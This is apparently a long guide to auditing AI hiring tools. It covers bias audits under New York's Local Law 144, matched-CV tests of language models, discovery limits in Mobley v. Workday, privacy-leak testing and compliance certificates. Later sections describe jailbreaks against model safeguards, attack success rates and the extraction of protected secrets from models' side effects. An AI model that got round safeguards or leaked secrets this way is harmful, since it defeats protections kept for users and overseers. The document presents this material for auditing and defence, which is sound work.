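Suppose the most selected group has a selection rate of 0.50. In a second group the tool selected 90 of 200 applicants, a rate of 0.45 and a ratio of 0.90. Another 100 applicants have no recorded group. Write *s* for the number selected in the second group, *a* for its known applicants and *x* for the applicants whose group is unknown. If all the unknown applicants belonged to the second group, its true selection rate would lie between

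*s*/(*a* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*a* + *x*)

The second group's selection rate would be 90/300 = 0.30 if the tool rejected all 100 and 190/300 = 0.63 if it selected them all. Dividing these rates by the first group's rate of 0.50 gives an impact ratio between 0.60 and 1.27. At the upper end, the second group would have the highest selection rate, and the first group's impact ratio would be 0.50/0.63, or 0.79.

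This case is extreme because it requires every unknown applicant to belong to the same group and have had the same result. If only half of the 100 belonged to the second group, the bounds would be 90/250 and 140/250, and the ratio would lie between 0.72 and 1.12.

The auditor can also narrow the range by using the tool's decisions on these applicants, which she knows even though she may not know their race. Suppose the tool selected 45 and rejected 55. In the worst case for the second group, it contains all 55 rejected applicants and none of the others, which gives a selection rate of 90/255 and a ratio of 0.71. In the best case, it contains only the 45 selected, which gives 135/245 and a ratio of 1.10. For this reason, Gerchick and colleagues want auditors to publish results for applicants whose group is unknown, which Local Law 144 does not require.

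Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of the published audits they collected lacked the sex or race of some applicants, and several lacked it for well over half. Where the number of these applicants was available, the researchers calculated bounds on the impact ratios. Under an extreme assumption about the missing data, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8, the four-fifths threshold. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of sexes and races as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. Neither percentage is an estimate of how many tools discriminate.

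### What the published audits contain

New York has no public register of these audits, so the team spent hundreds of hours searching employers' and auditors' websites. By early November 2024 it had found 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting the results for one tool and one kind of job as one audit. Two of the six authors work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against discrimination, but the team has published its data and code for others to check.

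At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, and none from comparing men with women overall.

An earlier study of 13 reports found that 96% of 386 ratios were above 0.8, which can be consistent with the 53% figure because a full audit covers many groups. If 4% of ratios are low and low ratios occur independently, an audit that reports 20 ratios has a 56% chance of including at least one low one. Some low ratios will also come from groups so small that a few decisions determine the result. The law lets auditors omit groups that make up less than 2% of the data, which often excludes Native American and Pacific Islander applicants. The 53% figure is therefore a reason to look more closely at particular tools, but it is a poor measure of how many are biased.

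Auditors calculated the ratio in different ways. The law requires dividing each group's rate by the highest group's rate, so no ratio should exceed 1. But 54% of the audits had at least one ratio above 1, usually because the auditor had left some groups out when choosing the highest rate.

About three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants. The law allows auditors to combine such records from several employers that use the same tool, and an employer can rely on the result even if little or none of the data is its own. Suppose the vendor's other customers have 4,500 male and 4,500 female applicants, and the tool selects 20% of each group. At the retailer, it selects 20% of 500 men but 12% of 500 women, a ratio of 0.60. In the combined data, it selects 1,000 of 5,000 men and 960 of 5,000 women, so the published ratio is 0.96. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how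 much of an employer's own data an audit contained. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted audits of HireVue's interview software that seem to include results from the same calculations.

Another 16% of the reports used test data, which the law permits when there are too few real records. In some of these audits, the auditor produced applicants' scores with a random number generator. Such an audit tests the generator, so it will nearly always find similar rates for large groups, regardless of how the tool treats people.

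The audits often omitted basic facts too. The researchers could not identify the kind of job in 62% of them, so an employer hiring warehouse staff could not tell whether a result came from warehouse applicants or software engineers. Companies still made broad claims. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version did not say how many people from each group had applied.

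### Employers decide whether the law applies to them

The published audits are also an unrepresentative sample. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers a few months after the law took effect. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, which summarises the study, gives totals of 14 audit reports and 12 notices for the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, only slightly higher rates than for the full group.

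Nobody can say how many of the employers without a published audit were breaking the law. The law covers a hiring tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could buy the same product and have different duties because one tells its recruiters to treat the score as decisive and the other tells them to treat it as one factor among several. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies and does not have to publish its decision. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer needed one.

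Employers have a reason to read the definition narrowly. A published ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected applicant sue, and the damages could exceed the fine for publishing nothing, which is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. An employer might also commission an audit, dislike the result and keep it private. Wright and colleagues suggest that this discretion may explain why nearly all the ratios they found were above 0.8. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some employers avoided the tools instead.

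The city has done little to reduce this uncertainty. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review of the first two years of enforcement, published in December 2025 by the State Comptroller, New York's chief public auditor. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one breach in 32 published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible breaches in the same set. The department relied on complaints, but 75% of the test calls about hiring tools that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's helpline never reached the department. Few applicants would ring anyway, since many do not know that software has screened them. The Comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), adds that the department had trouble identifying breaches when an employer did not disclose its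 use of AI.

Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when their paper appeared in June 2025. After the Comptroller's review, the department agreed to route complaints properly, train its staff, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. The demonstrations could matter most, because an inspector who watches a recruiter use the tool can judge whether the score decides who gets an interview. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how such tools affect employees, but a study does not oblige any employer to publish an audit.

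### Pairs of CVs that differ in one detail

A low impact ratio does not show why a group did worse. If women did worse, the tool may react to their names, or it may penalise career gaps, which more women than men have. The women who applied may also have had less experience than the men. A tester can check the first explanation by submitting the same CV twice, once under a woman's name and once under a man's.

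Economists used this method on human recruiters long before anyone used it on software. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented CVs. Employers replied to about one in 10 CVs with typically white names and about one in 15 with typically Black names. The researchers had assigned the names at random, so qualifications could not explain the difference.

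Software makes the method cheaper and more precise. Suppose an auditor gives the screening tool 1,000 CVs, each once with a man's name and once with a woman's. The tool selects 30 only under the man's name and 10 only under the woman's, and makes the same decision both times on the rest. The gap in selection rates is two percentage points. Its standard error (the typical size of a chance variation) is about √(30 + 10)/1,000, or 0.6 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If the auditor had instead compared 1,000 men with 1,000 different women, at selection rates of about 20%, the standard error would have been 1.8 points, and chance could easily have produced a two-point gap.

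She should not apply the four-fifths rule to the result. If the tool selects 20% of the CVs under men's names and 18% under women's, the ratio is 0.90, which would look harmless in a Local Law 144 audit. In a matched test, it means the name alone reduced women's chances of selection by a tenth.

Several studies have tested language models this way, with mixed results. An, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, had models score about 361,000 CVs for entry-level jobs after randomly assigning each applicant's apparent sex and race. The models scored women higher than similar men, and Black men lower than similar white men. At a given score cutoff, these differences would change an applicant's chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points.

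In *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions* (2025), David Rozado asked 22 models to choose between two CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and swapped the names to cancel out any difference in quality. The models chose the candidate with the woman's name about 57% of the time. They also tended to choose whichever candidate came first in the prompt. A tester who always listed the man first could have mistaken this preference for a bias towards men.

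Most tests for bias use short, artificial instructions, which can change the result. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that simple instructions not to discriminate appeared to work in an artificial test. When they added realistic details, such as a description of the company and an instruction to accept only the best candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups, with the models favouring Black and female candidates. A developer's test that finds no bias in the model alone is therefore weak evidence that a vendor's tool built on it is unbiased.

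Developers have since replaced the models in all three studies. An auditor can still repeat the studies on the current product, but the original results do not reliably predict which group that product will favour.

Testers can also change details other than the name. In *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening*, Glazko and colleagues (2024) added disability-related honours, such as a scholarship and a leadership award, to an otherwise identical CV. GPT-4 often ranked that CV below the plain one, although it listed more achievements. This test is useful to the retailer because Local Law 144 does not cover disability and employers seldom have enough data on disabled applicants to calculate a reliable ratio.

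A matched test, however, can detect only bias related to the differences the tester thought to introduce. If two CVs differ only in the name, a screening tool that marks down career gaps will mark both down equally. The test will show no bias, even though mothers lose interviews because of those gaps. Removing names from CVs will not necessarily remove bias, because a model can infer race from a university or sex from membership of a women's club.

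| Design | Real applicants | Real cutoff | Human decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 audit of a scoring tool | Usually, though perhaps another employer's | No, it uses the median | No |
| Local Law 144 audit of a selection tool | Usually, though perhaps another employer's | Yes, but pooled data may mix several | No |
| Matched CVs given to a model or tool | No | Only if the employer reveals it | No |
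| Matched applications sent to employers | No | Yes | Yes, up to the invitation to interview |

The human decision matters because recruiters do not reliably correct a biased tool. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people choose job candidates with recommendations from a simulated AI system. When the recommendations favoured one race, participants followed them up to 90% of the time. They chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates when they had no recommendations or neutral ones. The participants were online volunteers with nothing at stake in the hire, so experienced recruiters may behave differently. Still, an employer that describes its recruiters as a safeguard should compare the tool's ranking with their final choices.

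The retailer's auditor can combine the designs by calculating impact ratios from the retailer's records, at the retailer's cutoff, and then running matched CVs to find out whether names or other personal details contribute to any gap. Outsiders would find this much harder. They can test the underlying model if it is on public sale, but only the vendor's customers can use the tool itself. Outsiders could also send matched applications to the retailer, as Bertrand and Mullainathan did with employers, but they would learn only who got an interview, not whether the tool or a recruiter made the decision.

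### What a lawsuit can compel

Auditors see what a contract or a law entitles them to see. In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, question witnesses under oath and subpoena records from outsiders, and a judge can penalise anyone who refuses. *Mobley v. Workday*, the best-known case about AI hiring software, shows the uses and limits of these powers.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using its AI tools and was rejected every time, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). The judge dismissed the claim that Workday meant to discriminate but allowed claims of disparate impact, in which a practice that looks neutral disadvantages one group more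 than others. Impact ratios are evidence of disparate impact. Such private lawsuits have become more important because President Trump ordered federal agencies in April 2025 to stop using disparate impact to enforce civil rights law, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reported.

The plaintiffs asked for Workday's own bias tests and its customers' applicant records, the two things an auditor would most want. On 29 May 2026 a magistrate judge refused both requests. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026) explains that attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential legal advice, covered the tests because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to advise the company. Workday did not have to produce the applicant records because it had no legal right to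 demand them from its customers.

The plaintiffs therefore have to subpoena those records from employers, one at a time. Some employers told them to ask Workday instead. But the magistrate judge ordered Workday to hand over documents it had prepared for federal agencies about its own workforce, because it uses the same tools in its own hiring, and the district judge upheld the order in June. The documents may show what Workday knew about possible disparities, but they cover only one of the more than 11,500 organisations that use its software.

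The ruling on privilege gives companies a reason to keep their most informative tests secret. *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, a newsletter from Houston Harbaugh, a law firm that defends employers, advises them to separate testing for legal advice from testing for regulators. A company that follows this advice can publish the narrow calculation that Local Law 144 requires while its lawyers keep a more thorough one confidential. The magistrate judge decided that Workday did not have to reveal its bias tests just because it had mentioned them in a public fact sheet. Workday would probably risk losing the privilege if it used good results to defend itself in court. When a vendor's brochure mentions bias testing, a buyer should ask for the results.

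The lawsuit has still produced facts that no published audit contains. A Workday witness testified that employers received more than 356 million applications through its recruiting software in 2024. The latest filings also show that 112 employers had switched on one of the disputed features and nearly 500 had not, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). An auditor would need this information to compare similar employers with and without the feature.

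The court has not decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. In May 2025 it provisionally let applicants over 40 pursue the age claim together, and more than 15,000 have joined. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to represent much larger classes of applicants who allege discrimination by race, sex, age or disability. Workday opposed this on 10 November and also asked the court to stop the applicants over 40 from pursuing their claim as a group. A hearing on both questions is due on 9 March 2027.

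Workday and the applicants suing it disagree about whether there is one practice to judge. The district judge reasoned in 2025 that the same evidence could show whether Workday's system disadvantages older applicants, even if employers give its recommendations different weight. Workday replies that it is "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It argues that two companies built the three disputed features, that each customer chooses its own settings, and that there is no evidence that the features scored most of the people who joined the case. If customers' settings do differ that much, an employer could also learn very little about its own hiring from a bias audit that combines customers' results into one ratio.

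Workday also points out that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data obtained in the case did not include it. A judge cannot order a company to produce data that nobody recorded. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) advises employers to negotiate rights to their own applicant and scoring data, and to any bias test results, before signing with a vendor. The retailer should add voluntary questions about age, sex, race and disability to its application form, and store the answers where neither the tool nor the recruiters can access them.

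## Testing for leaks of personal and confidential data

An applicant's home address could leak from the CV-screening tool in three ways. The model could memorise it in training and repeat it to a stranger. The product around the model could expose it, for example through a badly protected login page. Or the vendor could give it to another company, even if all the software worked as intended. An auditor who tests only the model cannot detect the last two kinds of leak.

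| Leak | Evidence that can reveal it | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model repeats training data | The model's answers and probabilities, compared with its training data | The AI company, or the vendor if it trained the model further |
| The product exposes users' data | Security tests of logins, databases and connected tools; access logs | The vendor |
| The company passes data to others | Contracts, records of transfers, staff interviews, data that turns up elsewhere | The vendor and whoever received the data |

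### Getting a model to repeat its training data

In an extraction test, the auditor prompts a model to reproduce text it was trained on. Usually, the auditor gives the model the first half of a passage and checks whether it produces the second half word for word.

Commercial models can leak long passages of their training data. For *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to recover copyrighted books from four such models in August and September 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 reproduced 76.8% and 70.3% of the first Harry Potter book almost verbatim, without any safeguards being bypassed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8% once the researchers had bypassed its safeguards, and GPT-4.1 only 4.0%. Most of their experiments, which covered eleven books still in copyright, recovered 10% of the text or less.

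Models are more likely to memorise text that occurs many times in their training data, so they are less likely to memorise a CV than a bestseller. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates that language models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences, depending on the model and the measurement method.

Models sometimes repeat personal data from their training data. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) describes a test in which researchers prompted GPT-J-6B, an older open model, 5,000 times with a blank email header. On average, its replies contained 374 different email addresses from the Enron emails in its training data. The researchers checked each address against that data because a model asked for an email address will nearly always write something that looks like one.

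A model that gives a person's correct email address may have guessed it, since an employee's name and her company's name are often enough to work out her work email. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested three older multilingual models on training texts in 32 languages. The largest model completed the right email address in 1.08% of cases and the right phone number in 0.23%. Nearly all of these successes came when the prompt already contained much of the answer, such as a fax number that differed from the phone number by a digit or two. Without such clues, the success rate fell almost to zero. The person is exposed whether the model memorized her details or guessed them, but deleting her record from the training data will not stop a model from guessing.

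*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) recommends running the same test on similar texts that the model cannot have seen, to distinguish memorisation from guessing. In one such comparison, OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, had to supply the next ten tokens (words or parts of words) of Wikipedia passages. It did so correctly for 7.54% of the passages from its training data and 1.84% of the unseen ones, so about a quarter of the apparent extractions were not evidence of memorisation.

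Their method also gives a probability for a single text. If *k* of *N* unseen texts score at least as high as the suspect one, then

*p* = (*k* + 1)/(*N* + 1)

Suppose the auditor has 999 unseen CVs and four score at least as high as one applicant's. Then *p* is 5/1,000, so an unseen CV would score this well only about one time in 200. With only 99 unseen CVs, *p* could not fall below 1%. If she tests 1,000 applicants' CVs at the 1% level, she should expect about ten false alarms even if the model has seen none of them.

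A failed extraction proves much less than a successful one. The model may not have memorised the data, or the prompts may have failed to bring it out. For some books, Cooper and colleagues showed that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a passage even when the model's chance of producing it was around 1 in 10²⁷. An auditor who can see the model's probabilities could calculate that chance, but nobody could find such a passage by collecting answers. If 3,000 attempts recover nothing, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the success rate of those prompts, but someone may later find better ones.

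### Whether a record was in the training data

Sometimes the auditor needs to know only whether the developer trained the model on a particular record. If the vendor has promised never to train on customers' CVs, one confirmed case would show that it broke the promise. Auditors can try to detect such cases from the model's behaviour, using a technique called membership inference. Most methods measure how much probability the model assigns to the words of the record, since models tend to predict text better after training on it. Many require direct access to these probabilities, which the auditor may not have.

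These methods are still weak on large language models. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 of them on the OLMo 2 family. The best scored 0.68, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) tested a much more expensive attack, which required training more than 4,000 models for comparison, far more than an auditor could afford. It still scored below 0.7 under realistic training conditions.

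Their attack worked better when the training texts were repeated. It scored 0.62 on a small model trained once on every text, and 0.74 on a model of the same size trained twice on half as many texts. A vendor that trains a model repeatedly on the same few thousand CVs may therefore expose them more than the AI company exposes any one web page. Hayes and colleagues also found no correlation between whether membership inference could identify a text and whether they could extract it, so an auditor cannot substitute one test for the other.

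Many earlier studies reported better results because their training texts and unseen texts were of different sorts. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an auditor who uses books from before 2020 as training texts and books from after 2023 as unseen ones. A program could tell the two groups apart by their vocabulary and topics, even if the model revealed nothing. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points to "blind" methods that never use the model but can far outperform published attacks on the same test sets. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched the two groups, scores changed by as much as 0.42.

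The auditor of the screening tool could make the same mistake by comparing CVs from 2022 with CVs from 2026, which mention newer software. She can easily check for it by training a simple program to tell the two groups apart by their words alone. Shi and colleagues did this with their matched texts, and the program scored 0.50, no better than chance, as it should. If the groups do differ, Cebere and colleagues offer a statistical correction, but they tested it only on small models, and it works only if the two groups overlap.

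### Planted records

The auditor can avoid mismatched groups by randomly choosing which records go into the training data. Suppose the vendor trains its own scoring model on past CVs. The auditor invents 2,000 CVs, has the vendor add a random 1,000 to the training data as "canaries", and withholds the other 1,000. If the trained model's outputs differ between the two groups by more than chance would explain, the model has retained information about the canaries.

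*Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues, 2026), a Google paper, used 3,000 canaries in each group. A language model wrote them, with settings that made the text unusual enough to be memorable but still similar to real data. Because the canaries contain nobody's secrets, the auditor can read them freely and insert some several times to see how repetition affects memorisation. The paper recommends planting them in the training run that produces the final model, so that the result applies to the model customers will use.

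Testing with canaries, which are made-up records planted in the training data, requires the developer's help. An auditor who arrives after training cannot use this test unless the developer trains the model again. Cebere and colleagues describe an "accountability gap", in which outsiders are least able to test the large, closed systems that pose the greatest privacy risks. Even a cooperative developer could treat the canaries differently from real records, so the auditor should also check the training logs.

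*Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (Rossi, Marek and colleagues, 2026) suggests testing a finished model with random strings that were already in its training data, such as shortened web links and the codes that programmers use to identify files. An auditor who knows some of these strings can generate any number of new ones in the same format and test whether the model rates the originals as more likely. The method suits models trained on computer code better than a model trained on CVs, unless the CVs carry randomly generated application numbers.

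### From detection rates to epsilon

Canaries can also test a claim of *differential privacy*, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect a trained model. Developers usually achieve it by capping each record's influence during training and adding random noise. The guarantee covers every possible outcome:

P(outcome with the record) ≤ *e*^ε × P(outcome without the record) + δ

A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for failure. Now let the outcome be that the auditor's test labels a record as training data. If the record was in the data, the probability of this is the true positive rate (TPR). If it was not, the probability is the false positive rate (FPR). The guarantee then requires TPR ≤ *e*^ε × FPR + δ, which rearranges to

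ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ)/FPR)

Suppose the test detects 20% of the planted CVs, raises a false alarm on 1% of those kept back, and δ is close to zero. Then ε is at least ln(0.20/0.01), or about 3. If the vendor had advertised an ε of 1, this result would contradict the claim, because at that ε a test with a 1% false alarm rate can detect at most about 2.7% of the planted CVs.

The auditor has to allow for chance before she says so. *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022) points out that with a single lucky detection and no false alarms, the formula gives an infinite ε. *Canaries in the Bank* (2026) therefore replaces the TPR with the lowest value consistent with the data and the FPR with the highest. If 200 of 1,000 planted CVs and 10 of 1,000 others test positive, the bound at 95% confidence falls from 3 to about 2.3. With the same percentages but only 100 CVs in each group, it falls to about 0.8,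 which no longer contradicts the vendor. (These figures treat each CV as an independent trial. Canaries in a single training run can affect one another, so auditors use a modified formula there.)

The formula gives only a lower bound on ε. A weak test that detects nothing yields an ε of zero for any model, no matter how much the model leaks. An upper bound requires a mathematical proof for the training procedure and a check that the developer's code follows that procedure.

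### A hiring chatbot with the password 123456

In mid-2025 the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry examined McHire, a website that uses a chatbot from Paradox.ai to screen McDonald's job applicants. A login page for Paradox staff accepted "123456" as both username and password. According to SecurityWeek, Paradox had also failed to secure an interface that gave access to every applicant's chats. Krebs on Security (2025) reports that the weak password exposed 64 million records, including names, email addresses and phone numbers.

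Paradox replied that the researchers had downloaded only five chats containing applicants' information, that nobody else had used the account, and that no data had become public. It also said its other customers were unaffected.

No test of the chatbot's answers would have found this flaw, because anyone who guessed the password could read other applicants' details even if the model refused every request for them.

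Paradox's security audits did not prevent it either. In February 2019 the company announced that it had passed audits against two well-known standards, SOC 2 Type II and ISO 27001. It later acknowledged that its yearly penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into a system, had missed the account, which had been idle since 2019. Paradox told Krebs on Security that at the time of the 2019 audit it had not held its contractors to its own security standards. It is unclear whether the account existed at the time of the audits or fell within their scope. A penetration tester told to try common passwords on every login page, including staff logins, would probably have found the account quickly.

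A product can also leak information that the model receives while it works, such as a password or an applicant's file. An auditor who asks the model for the secret and searches its reply can miss a leak. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, gave eight commercial models a secret number and told them to protect it. The models refused all 160 direct requests, but the secret slightly altered their answers to harmless questions. A program trained to recognise these changes recovered a full four-digit number from Claude Opus 4.6 in 82% of cases. For two of the eight models, the program did no better than chance on secrets of four digits or more.

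The attack required the program to know the secret's length and the instructions to name the particular value to protect. But in another experiment, Fairoze and colleagues inferred facts such as health conditions from a model's routine answers, much more successfully than a method that only looked for disclosures in the text. The vendor can reduce this risk by giving the model only the data it needs. To check, the auditor can read what the tool sends to the model with each CV. If that includes the applicant's date of birth or notes about other candidates, she has found a weakness without running an attack.

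### What SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001 attest

Promise Legal's *SOC 2 Compliance Roadmap for Startups (2025)* describes SOC 2 as a security audit standard for service organisations. An accounting firm examines and reports on a company's controls, the procedures meant to protect its systems and data. Every report covers security, and the company decides whether to add other subjects, such as confidentiality and privacy. A Type I report gives an opinion on the design of the controls on a particular date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, often three to twelve months.

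The company describes its own system, and the auditor tests samples of the controls in that description. The auditor's report can therefore be accurate and still miss a forgotten test account. It also does not normally cover whether an AI model has memorised anyone's data.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a standard for managing AI. A certificate attests that an organisation has a working system of policies, responsibilities and risk assessments for its AI, and that it reviews and improves that system. (ISO 27001 does much the same for information security.) A certified vendor should have a process for deciding whether to run extraction tests, but the certificate does not show whether the vendor's tool would pass one.

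All of this assumes that the auditor did the work. In March 2026 an anonymous writer called DeepDelver accused Delve, a start-up that automates compliance paperwork, of fabricating evidence for SOC 2 and ISO 27001 and sending customers to audit firms that approved the reports without proper checks. The writer's article, *Delve*, also alleged that the company hosted web pages listing security measures that nobody had put in place. According to Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal*, a leaked spreadsheet linked to hundreds of draft reports, and an analysis of 494 SOC 2 reports found conclusions written in advance. Captain Compliance also sells compliance services, so it has a commercial interest in the story.

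Delve denied the accusations and said that independent auditors, not Delve, issue the final reports. It has since left Y Combinator, the start-up programme that backed it, but that does not settle whether the allegations are true. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) treats them as unproven and warns that companies that relied on flawed certificates could face legal liability.

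The retailer should ask the vendor for the full SOC 2 report, since a badge on a website doesn't include the details. The report identifies the audit firm, the period and the systems covered, and a Type II report also lists the tests and any failures. The retailer can contact the audit firm to confirm that it issued the report.

### Facebook's clean privacy assessment

Data can also reach outsiders through a channel that works as designed. Around 2014, a researcher's quiz app collected data about Facebook users and their friends, using access Facebook then gave app developers. The researcher passed the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that later worked for Donald Trump's presidential campaign. EPIC (2018), a privacy group, puts the number of people affected at 87 million.

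A 2012 order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, required Facebook to get an outside assessment of its privacy practices every two years. Facebook chose the accounting firm PwC. PwC's April 2017 report covered the two years to 11 February 2017 and found that "Facebook's privacy controls were operating with sufficient effectiveness". Facebook had learned during that period, in late 2015, that user data had been transferred to Cambridge Analytica. MIT Technology Review noted that it was not known whether PwC had been told.

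MediaPost's *Facebook Received Positive Audit, Despite Cambridge Analytica Data Transfers* reports that PwC based its opinion on the privacy programme "set forth in Management's Assertion", a statement in which Facebook describes its own controls and declares that they work. An assessor who starts from such a statement might confirm that staff review new apps, as the company says they do, without asking where the apps' developers send the data. William Kovacic, a former FTC commissioner, told the Daily Herald that the country had been trying to oversee privacy "on the cheap".

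In 2019 the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion and imposed a new order, which took effect in 2020 after a court approved it. The assessor must now gather facts, take samples and run tests independently, and may not rely primarily on management's assertions. The FTC can approve or remove the assessor, and Facebook may not mislead the assessor. When someone compromises the data of 500 or more users, Facebook must generally report the incident to the FTC and the assessor within 30 days of discovering it. A rule like this might have brought the Cambridge Analytica transfer to PwC's attention.

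The first results under the new order were less favourable. In May 2023 the FTC reported that the new assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme of Meta, formerly Facebook. Meta called the FTC's accompanying proposal for tighter restrictions a political stunt. Because the assessor had changed along with the rules, the new rules may not fully explain the less favourable findings.

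The retailer can write similar duties into its contract with the vendor, including prompt notice to the auditor of any unauthorised transfer. The auditor should then list every company that receives applicants' data, starting with the AI company, which may receive the text of each CV when its model scores the applicant. She needs to check how long that company keeps the text and whether it may train models on it. She can also submit a few invented applicants, each with an email address used nowhere else. If a stranger writes to one of those addresses, the data has leaked somewhere along the chain. If nobody writes, the data may still have leaked to someone who has not used the address.

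## Testing for misuse by customers

If a manager at a retailer uses a CV-screening tool to pick out likely union members, an auditor who tests only for bias and leaks will not detect the misuse.

Misuse is harder to audit than bias because customers can adapt to avoid detection, which a biased tool does not do. A customer who gets a refusal can try again or switch to another product. The evidence of misuse is also in usage logs, which belong to the vendor.

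Misuse is usually a tiny share of requests. If one request in 100,000 is misuse, an auditor who reads 10,000 requests at random has less than a 10% chance of seeing any. She could use software to search the whole log, but if it catches 90% of misuse and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary requests, then in a log of 10 million requests it will flag 90 real cases among about 100,000 false alarms.

An auditor would need separate evidence to determine whether the safeguards refuse forbidden requests, whether the product makes a wrongdoer more capable, and whether customers are misusing it now.

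### Whether the safeguards refuse

Outside testers check safeguards by trying to get past them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) does this for leading models and works with their developers to fix weaknesses. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, states that its testers found a universal jailbreak, a technique that overrides safeguards across many kinds of harmful request, in every system they tested. The effort required varied widely, and for some kinds of request, one model took 40 times as much expert effort to break as another released six months earlier.

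Some tests estimate what misuse would cost an attacker, which is more informative than a pass or a fail. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, tested four models under identical conditions to estimate how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300. The testers failed to break those on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but a more skilled or better-funded team might succeed.

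A low failure rate can also mislead. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of one testing company's results, gives the chance that a single attempt will break a model's safeguards. For chemical weapons, the November 2026 figures were 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If *q* is the chance for one attempt, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is

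1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

With 50 attempts, this comes to about 51% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 95% for Gemini 4 Neon. This calculation and the rule of three both assume that attempts are independent, but real attempts are not. An unskilled attacker may fail 50 times for the same reason, while a skilled one learns from each failure. The developer may also close the account before either finishes.

A passing result on a misuse test does not last, because one person who finds a way around the safeguards can tell everyone else. When outsiders find a weakness before release, the developer may repair it and launch a version that no outsider has tested. An audit report should give the testers' skill and the hours they spent as well as the usual scope, and say whether anyone retested the repairs.

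Most public tests of this kind concern weapons and hacking, so they would not cover the manager's question about unions. The auditor of the screening tool has to write her own test requests, starting from the uses that the vendor's contract forbids. She should also include legitimate requests that look similar. A retailer hiring a labour relations manager has good reason to ask which candidates have negotiated with unions, and a tool that refuses every request mentioning unions would be useless for that search.

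### Whether the product adds to a wrongdoer's ability

Testers often turn off a model's safeguards to find out what it could do for an attacker. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into a simulated, well-defended computer network in every completed run, with no human help. AISI had disabled their cyber safeguards, and it warns that the results do not reflect public versions with safeguards on. Such a test can show a buyer how much the safeguards need to prevent, but not how well they work.

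Even a capable model may not help a particular person much. To measure that, researchers compare people who have the model with people who do not. In one such study, AISI found that non-experts with AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory plan for recovering a virus, compared with a group that had only the internet. (If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, odds 4.7 times as high would mean 54% in the AI group.)

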